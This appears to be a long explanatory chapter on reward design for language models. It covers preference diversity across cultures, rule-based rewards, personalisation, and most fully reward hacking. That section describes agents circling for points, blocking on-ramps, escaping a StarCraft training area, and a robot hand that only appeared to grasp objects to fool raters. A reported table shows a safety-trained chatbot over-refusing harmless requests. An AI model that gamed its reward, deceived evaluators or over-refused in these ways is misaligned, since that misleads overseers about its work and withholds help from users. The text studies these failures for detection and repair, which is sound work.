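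The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, Llama-7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also found that samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so chance may explain part of the regional shifts. Different groups also asked somewhat different questions, but people disagreed even when their prompts were nearly identical, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

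One test of how much the choice of labellers matters had various samples choose one model for everybody. When 100 men chose for the whole US sample, the average rating tended to be lower than when 100 people of any gender chose. Choices by 100 white participants worked well for the population as a whole but worse for non-white participants, so a good average can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model in the US sample would be a participant's first choice only about 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random, compared with 25% by chance. The 45% does not measure how strongly people disagreed, because a vote split between several similar replies could also fall short of a majority.

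Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured disagreement more directly by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. They asked each person to choose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, the replies differed on one of two scales from the World Values Survey, either secular versus traditional values or self-expression versus survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security). In every country, many people fell clearly on each side of both scales. National borders are therefore a poor guide to when a reward will fail, since even a developer who serves only the United States has users who want opposite answers.

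The 21 language models in the same study nearly always leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies in English, and their scores covered only 41% of people's preferences. This limits what new labels can capture, because developers usually ask labellers to compare several replies sampled from language models. On average, a set of four such replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time, so a labeller who wanted one usually could not express that preference.

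Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested the consequences with the PRISM prompts. They had a language model choose whichever reply best matched a given value, such as traditional values, and trained chatbots on those choices. When the replies came from one model or from all 21, the fine-tuned chatbots beat their original versions on that value only about as often as chance. The win rates rose to around 70–90% when the researchers instead asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". Because the same language model supplied the labels and judged the results, this experiment tests whether the replies are varied enough to learn from, not how well the method learns real people's wishes. Still, a developer who hires new labellers and shows them the usual replies may pay for labels with little information about how the populations' preferences differ. Generating more varied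 replies costs little by comparison.

Reward models also perform unevenly across languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one appropriate reply out of four, across ten cultures that each have their own language. Among the ten best models overall, the one with the highest score in English (77.5%) had the lowest scores in Thai (68.6%) and Vietnamese (64.3%). A developer who chose from these ten by English score would have picked the worst one for Thai and Vietnamese users. The models did worst on questions about values and best on questions about safety.

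These scores are only indirect evidence about preferences. A language model wrote each correct reply with the help of a reference text about the culture, so a reward model can fail because it lacks local knowledge. The prompts also varied between languages, so comparing models within a language is safer than comparing languages. Still, when Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 different reward models, the reward models' scores on the team's test explained over 60% of the variation in the chatbots' performance on cultural tasks. Scores on a test translated from English explained less than 10%, so translating an existing dataset is unlikely to fully replace collecting local data.

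Switching to another reward model may also leave the same groups at a disadvantage. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favour the opinions of some social groups over others. How closely a model's scores matched a group's opinions depended more on the model than on the group, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order.

### When the rules change

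Labels can become wrong for existing users too, when the developer changes what it wants the system to do. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at OpenAI, where safety guidelines change as models improve and people use them differently. It also reports that some annotators who ranked replies to messages about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country. Fixing such problems often requires relabelling old data or collecting more.

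Their alternative splits the guidelines into statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model, the *grader*, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for reply c to prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_RM(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

where R_RM is the score from an existing reward model trained on helpfulness, and the features φᵢ come from the grader's probabilities. This is the weighted sum from the earlier example, but with features that people have defined in words.

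The rules determine which of two replies is better, and a program adjusts the weights to match. If reply a should rank above reply b, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

which reaches zero once a leads by at least one point. With between 18 and 23 features for each type of request, fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. A language model writes the example replies, so when a guideline changes, the team can edit the rules, generate new examples and refit. It still has to train the chatbot again. The human labelling consisted of 518 replies, which the researchers used to check and improve the grader's instructions.

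Mu and colleagues compared this method with reward models trained on human safety labels. Human evaluators judged the resulting chatbots:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The chatbot trained on human safety labels was the safest, but it refused far more harmless requests. An earlier version had refused all of them. Only a third of the labelled data for harmless requests included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model had not learned that refusing them was wrong. The researchers fixed the data by hand before the comparison, so better-planned labelling might remove some of the extra refusals.

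Rules reduce the cost of updating a reward only for behaviour that people can describe precisely. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to apply to judgements such as essay quality, and they still relied on human preferences for general helpfulness. They also needed a large grader. The largest one they tried judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, compared with 75% for the next largest. For a new population, someone has to know what the rules should be. A rule can require a local hotline number, but the chatbot can't follow it without information about which country the user is in.

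### Adapting to one person from a few labels

Researchers have proposed many *personalised reward models*, which combine labels from many people with a few from each new user. This could remove most of the cost of collecting labels again, but it moves some of the work to the users. As *PerSPL* (2026) points out, every label requires the user to read and compare replies, so a new user will supply only a handful, which limits what any method can learn. A fairly reliable answer carries 0.37 bits, as calculated earlier, so 19 comparisons carry about 7 bits, enough at best to pick out one of about 120 types of user. That might be enough to recover a few weights, but it is very little for learning a new feature.

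The largest of these tests with real people found a small benefit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same model trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third was a personalised version that also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt. The training used comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but the study tests the same idea.

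On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the standard model and the personalised version 5.8 points above it, so about three quarters of the improvement came without personalisation. The 1.5-point difference between the two versions was statistically significant, but they did not differ significantly when participants ranked the chatbots after talking to them. Some of the improvement over the standard model came from longer replies, which people tended to prefer, though the personalised version kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for length.

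The personalised model may have had too little to learn from, so this does not mean that people want nearly the same things. The median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the replies being compared varied little in values. The experiment also did not test the method on new users, because every participant's ratings were in the training data. For an unknown user, the method uses a code that represents common preferences.

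Most other evidence comes from simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three widely used tests of personalised reward models, all with constructed preferences. In one, PersonalLLM, each simulated user's preferences combine the scores of existing reward models. If that combination is a weighted sum, the users differ only in their weights, so a few labels should be enough. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a method will work for people who care about something the existing models do not measure.

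Kirk, Liu and colleagues compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations. Its overall ranking of the chatbots was close to the human one, but it identified an individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This fell to 32% when the simulated users held their own conversations. The participants' own ratings matched their explicit first choice 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for estimating which chatbot people like on average while missing the individual differences that personalisation is meant to capture.

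Better tests need more data from real people than is usually available. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) sensibly kept half of the users out of the initial training to serve as newcomers. Of its two datasets, PRISM had 1,287 users but only about six conversations from each, while a set of Reddit post summaries had about 3,750 comparisons from each user but only 40 users.

Labels may not be the best source of information about a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared several personalised reward models with a program that ranked texts using a profile of the user's past content and no preference labels. On data from Amazon, Yelp and Google, the program did as well as VPL, which had labels from each user. VPL was the best of the methods that represent a user's reward as a combination of shared parts. The comparison measured word overlap between the chosen text and a reference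 text, which may differ from what the user would have preferred. The program also needs a history, which a new user may not have.

The information a developer collects about a person may stay accurate for some time. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the description of a good AI system they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Seeing their own words again may have encouraged them to agree. Nearly half changed their description when given the chance, but most of the changes were small.

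## What reward hacking is and why training finds the flaws in a reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect that goal and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

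The boat is like the bicycle that got more reward by riding in circles than by reaching its destination. DeepMind (2020) described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, but OpenAI's researchers had not added those points to help the agent learn. They used the game's own score, which looked suitable. They could have found the problem by comparing the points for finishing the race with the points for a few minutes in the lagoon, but only if someone had thought of staying in the lagoon as a strategy.

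### A definition that almost every proxy fails

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J_proxy(π) be the average return of policy π under the proxy, and let J_true(π) be its average return under the intended objective, written as a reward function. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

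J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy return but lowers the intended return. In CoastRunners, π could be a policy that finishes the race and π′ the policy that circles in the lagoon.

Skalse and colleagues illustrated the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the owner's values. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms at 2 points and the attic at 1.

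Rounding can cause the same problem as leaving rooms out. A proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable if the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

Even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable if the robot can choose rooms at random. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten. It averages 0.9 points under the proxy and 1.9 under the owner's reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, its proxy score rises to 1 and its score under the owner's reward falls to 1.

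The main theorem generalises this example. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state. If the policy can shift these frequencies by small amounts in any direction, some shift will raise one return and lower the other, unless the two rewards agree about every shift. Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies that has room for such small changes, then one of three things is true:

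- The proxy gives every policy in the set the same return.
- The intended reward gives every policy in the set the same return.
- The two rewards rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

Two different rewards can rank policies identically. For example, doubling a reward keeps the ranking, and so does potential-based shaping. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the set of policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set containing policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the intended reward does.

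Summaries of the result often leave these exceptions out. The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes the result as requiring the proxy to be a multiple of the true reward.

The theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose proxy return is within some small margin of the best, and to the set of all policies that are nearly, but not completely, deterministic. A designer should therefore expect almost any imperfect proxy to be hackable in this sense.

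However, the definition does not measure how much harm a proxy could do or how likely training is to cause it. It treats a loss of a thousandth of a point in intended return the same as a disaster. A proxy can also count as hackable because of a policy with a low proxy return and a high intended return, even if no training run would find that policy. Skalse and colleagues gave the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They called their definition "arguably too strict" and emphasised that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

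### Comparing the trained policy with existing behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to how designers choose proxies. A designer usually picks a measure that tracks the objective for some typical behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, since faster traffic usually means shorter commutes.

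Their definition starts with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards like the negative of the true reward, which would certainly produce bad behaviour but is not a reasonable proxy.

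Laidlaw and colleagues checked that the definition captured familiar cases of reward hacking. In all five of their environments, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy. They then trained agents on the proxy alone and measured the true reward, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | After training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
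| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramp by stopping on it. Cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so the average speed rose, but everyone on the ramp was stuck. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the correlation under normal driving was little evidence of what would happen if cars did.

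*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. However, whether an agent counts as reward hacking now depends on the base policy. The boat in the lagoon is reward hacking compared with human players who finish the race, but perhaps not compared with an untrained agent that drives into a wall. The definition also misses an agent that improves slightly on the base policy but spends most of its effort on something useless.

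Both definitions also require someone to decide which reward is the true one. In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues treated the patient's health as the true objective and a reward that emphasised the cost of insulin as the proxy. The researchers who first used this simulator to study reward hacking had done the reverse.

### Failures that look similar

An agent can fail in several ways that resemble reward hacking but call for different repairs. The boat race illustrates them:

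| What the boat does | Proxy reward | Intended objective | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs into a wall and stays there | Low | Low | Incompetence |
| Wins by a route nobody had thought of | High | High | Welcome surprise |
| Circles in the lagoon | High | Low | Reward hacking |
| Overwrites the score in the computer's memory | High | Low | Reward tampering |
| Heads north on a new course because every training course ended in the north | High in training, low on the new course | High in training, low on the new course | Goal misgeneralisation |

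More training may fix incompetence, but it tends to make reward hacking worse. A designer needs to see both the proxy score and the behaviour to tell the two apart.

Whether an unexpected behavior is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah that learned to cartwheel, which beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Cartwheeling is a welcome discovery if the designer wanted only speed, but it is reward hacking if the designer wanted a gait for a real robot.

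*Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor. Skalse and colleagues treated it as a special case of reward hacking. A reward function can in principle penalise tampering if the state records its effects, so the boundary between tampering and other hacking is not sharp.

In *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent learns a policy that earns the reward in training but pursues a different goal when conditions change. This can happen even when the reward is entirely correct. For example, a boat trained only on courses that end in the north may learn to always head north. It needs training courses that end in other directions, and rewriting the reward would not help.

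### Picking the best of many candidates

Part of the explanation for reward hacking is statistical and applies to any process that chooses by an imperfect score. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error:

proxy = value + error

If value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the proxy is an unbiased measure of value. But the answer with the highest score probably has a high value and a positive error. On average, it scores 3.55 on the proxy but has a value of only 1.77.

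Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula behind this. For normal distributions with a mean of zero,

expected value given the proxy score = proxy score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance. Here the variances are equal, so half of the score is value and half is error. If the error's standard deviation were 2, only a fifth of the score would be value, and the best of 100 answers would score 5.61 with a value of 1.12.

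Selecting from more candidates increases the gap between score and value:

| Candidates | Best proxy score | Value of that candidate | Value if the proxy had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Its effect is fairly mild in this example. The designer is disappointed, but the chosen answer still improves as the number of candidates grows. Explaining why true performance *falls* requires a further assumption, such as errors with a different distribution or a proxy that omits something important.

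### Rare errors of enormous size

Suppose instead that the error is usually small but occasionally huge, with probability 1/x² of exceeding any x above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error will typically be over 100, while almost every value lies between −4 and 4. The program therefore nearly always picks the candidate with the largest error, whatever its value. The winner's value averages about 0.03, compared with 2.72 when the errors were normal, so choosing from 10,000 candidates is barely better than choosing one at random.

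Errors like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such an error is independent of the value and its tail is heavy enough relative to the value's, the average value of the selected candidates returns to its starting level as the required score rises. If the error has light enough tails and the value has no upper limit, the average value instead grows without limit.

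Their main result concerns a common safeguard in RLHF, a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The penalty uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the new policy's probability of giving answer x and Q(x) is the original policy's. It measures how much more likely the new policy's answers have become, averaged over those answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

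The KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting rare, huge errors. With the error distribution above, the original policy's error exceeds 1,000,000 in one of every trillion answers. If training raises this to one in 100,000, the average proxy reward goes up by at least 10 points, but the KL is only about 0.00015 nats, because the policy almost always behaves as before. If the errors were normally distributed, an error of that size would be so rare that the same change would require a KL of about five million nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policy achieves arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL, while doing no better than the original policy on the intended objective.

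They then examined two language reward models to see whether this danger was realistic. The scores that Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately normally distributed. A search for texts with unusually high scores found no extreme scores either. A policy that gave the best of these texts 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the original and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

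This is reassuring about those two models, but it does not show that a KL penalty is enough. The theorem for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues thought was probably false in practice. If a reward model overrates long answers, and answers tend to get worse past some length, optimisation can reduce quality without any extreme errors.

### When the proxy leaves something out

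In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied proxies that perfectly measure some of the things the user values and ignore the rest. Their example is a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, but attention is limited, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is hard to measure, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

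Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy then moves the system through these states:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

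The first half of the optimisation raises both scores, so a designer who checks the system midway might conclude that the proxy works. Continuing makes the total worse than it was at the start, because each further gain in revenue and engagement uses attention that would have been worth more elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. They also worked out when the loss can be arbitrarily large. The attributes must compete for limited resources, and pushing any attribute towards positive or negative infinity must eventually bring the total value below any fixed level. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy of the kind they studied eventually leaves the user below any given level of value.

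These conditions matter for the salary agent. It can often win a larger raise by being less friendly, so an agent trained only on the raise has an incentive to use up as much goodwill as it can. If being friendly didn't reduce the raise, a reward that ignored friendliness might do little harm.

### How far a reward model can be optimised

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation of reward models for language. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have required too many labels, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold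 model.

Gao and colleagues optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model. For each method, they measured the distance from the original policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats.

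In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score generally kept rising. A simple formula fitted the gold score for each method, with constants α and β that depend on the reward model. The peaks follow from setting the derivative of each formula to zero:

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
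| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain has vanished | Twice the peak distance | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would take over 40 times as much computation and lower the gold score from 1.25 to 1.16, even though the proxy score would rise.

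Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then successfully used it to predict results for up to 60,000. They were less sure about the reinforcement learning formula close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues interpreted α as partly reflecting the selection of lucky errors, and β as mostly reflecting failures on answers unlike those in the training data. The padded chatbot answers described earlier are an example of such failures. They also pointed out that independent, normally distributed errors could never make the gold score fall, so lucky errors of that kind cannot fully explain the fall.

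Larger reward models and more labels both gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance, so a very small label budget may buy almost nothing. The effect of fresh labels is harder to estimate. If a developer divides the training into k rounds and collects new labels before each, the formula becomes

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

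The best distance and the gold score at the peak are then both k times as large. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption and expected the formula to fail for large k. Still, the formula suggests why buying labels in several rounds can be worth more than buying them all at the start.

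The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people, because it applies one consistent standard, whereas human labels are noisy and reflect many people's tastes. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar setup and found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack even the large reward model they treated as the truth.

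Later work has confirmed the rise and fall but left the exact formula in doubt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, and found that they over-optimise too. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers with half the error of a quadratic formula in KL. But a quadratic formula in d fitted about as well, so the data do not clearly favour a formula with a logarithm.

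*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a new formula from information theory and tests it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives tried. The paper notes that performance may level off instead of falling. Because this study also used a model to supply the labels, the size of the effect with human judges remains uncertain.

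### Why more capable agents can do worse

Reward hacking also occurs with hand-written rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed this in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents of different sizes on each, and measured the intended reward. The largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

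| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the intended reward fall as agents grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Penalises harm to health too little | No | – |
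| COVID-19 restrictions | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | – |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Insulin doses | Counts health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

When the traffic agent was rewarded for speed, small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the ramp instead, which made the proxy reward jump and the intended reward collapse. A designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen a sensible policy and no warning, because those networks had not found the behaviour that exploited the flaw.

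Larger agents in the COVID-19 simulation imposed restrictions earlier, before there were visible signs of infection, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this strategy as a failure because early restrictions would be politically damaging, and the proxy ignored that damage.

The insulin example is more debatable. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. The result is reward hacking if the patient wants the cheapest treatment, as Pan and colleagues assumed, but a patient who mainly wants to avoid a dangerous drop in blood sugar would consider it a success.

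Besides growing larger, agents can become more capable by training for longer or controlling their actions more precisely. The Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement caused no problem as networks grew, but with longer training the intended reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the intended reward. A reward that passes a test with one kind of agent may therefore fail when the team improves the training method or the robot's sensors.

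The researchers deliberately wrote flawed rewards, so the five failures out of nine are not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The experiments are better evidence of what happens when a reward is flawed. Hacking occurred even where the proxy and intended reward were strongly correlated, so a high correlation in early tests is weak evidence that training won't lead to hacking. The correlation also depends on the behaviour used to measure it. When speed was the proxy for short commutes, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation among trajectories from their own agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under a model of human driving.

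Gao and colleagues' results appear to conflict with the finding that larger agents hack more. When they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. But they compared only two sizes, and both policies were language models that could already write fluent answers. Pan and colleagues trained their agents from scratch, and the smallest ones may have been unable to carry out the exploit. Extra capability probably matters most when the flaw takes skill to exploit.

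### Why a low test error is not enough

A developer usually tests a reward model on labelled answers that were not in its training data. Good results on this test do not guarantee that training against the reward model will produce a good policy, because mistakes on answers the original policy would rarely have produced have little effect on the results.

Suppose the original policy gives a certain meaningless reply once in every 10,000 answers. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, between 0 and 5, but gives this reply 10 points when its true score is 0. The average error on test answers is 10 / 10,000, or 0.001 points. The reward model also puts 99.98% of random pairs in the right order, since only one pair in 5,000 includes the meaningless reply. A policy that maximises this reward gives the meaningless reply every time, so it gets 10 points per answer from the reward model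 while its true score is 0.

Training has made the reply 10,000 times as common, so the average error has grown from 0.001 to 10. In general, if no answer becomes more than k times as common, the average error can grow by at most a factor of k. A developer can therefore rely on a low test error only if the policy stays close enough to the one that produced the test answers. Testing more answers of the same kind reduces the problem only slowly, because a sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing the reply, and the reward model may overrate thousands of other rare replies.

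Laidlaw and colleagues proved a more general bound. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits situations that were rare under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.99 and the new policy spends all its time in one situation. If the base policy was in that situation a tenth of the time, χ² is 9, and a proxy gain above 0.42 guarantees some improvement. If the base policy was there once in 10,000 steps, χ² is 9,999 and the proxy gain has to exceed 14. A policy that misses this threshold may still be good, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

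Researchers often judge a learned reward by the performance of the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues instead used the finished reward model to train new agents that started from random behaviour, and found that this could fail. A likely reason is that the labels had corrected the reward model's mistakes only in the situations the first agent visited. A new agent explores differently and can find mistakes that the labels did not correct. A developer may therefore need to buy more labels to reuse a reward model that worked once.

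### Whether the agent has to want reward

In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to decide which actions to make more likely, and the resulting policy may contain no representation of reward. Some researchers therefore object to describing agents as "exploiting" a reward, since this can suggest that agents understand the reward and want more of it. On this view, predictions that an agent will pursue reward for its own sake need a separate argument.

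The argument from selection holds even though the objection is right about what an agent must want. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the language model never receives a reward and its parameters do not change. A separate program scores the finished answers and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues still found that selecting from too many answers made the chosen answer worse. The definition by Skalse and colleagues does not depend on motives either, because they use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards policies with more proxy reward.

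The objection does limit what selection can explain, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries. A reward can therefore contain a serious flaw that no agent ever finds. The boat had to enter the lagoon and hit some targets before the algorithm could make circling there more likely. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to get language models to learn hacking through reinforcement learning. An agent that understood the reward and wanted more of it could look for flaws deliberately, including ones it had never met in training. Otherwise, how soon a flaw does damage depends on how widely the agent explores and how much skill the exploit requires.

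## What reward hacking adds to the work of reward design

A designer who suspects a flaw in a reward has to find it, fix it and retrain the agent. Finding the flaw is hard because teams usually track the proxy reward during training, and this reward rises whether the agent is doing the task or exploiting the flaw.

### A second measure of the goal

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from researchers across machine learning. In one, a team trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to leave the area the training program controlled. The game's built-in player then took over the army and fought competently. A rising win rate would not have exposed this,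 because the battles were going well.

A team needs a second measure of the intended objective, one that does not share the proxy's flaw, to notice a hack. But designers use a proxy because they have no measure of that objective that is accurate and easy to apply, which they could train on instead.

Sometimes the second measure is easy to obtain. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady wave, and the winning circuit earned a near-perfect score. An oscilloscope showed that the frequency of its output was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals looked stable during the two milliseconds that the scoring program sampled.

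In other cases, the second measure requires the same resources the proxy was meant to save. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it, since learned simulators can take much less compute to run than real environments. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these do not work in the real game. A developer can catch this only by testing the agent in the real game.

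Collecting more human judgements does not help if they repeat the original error. When researchers at OpenAI had people judge whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. More labels from the same camera would have repeated the error, so the researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth.

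### Patching and retraining

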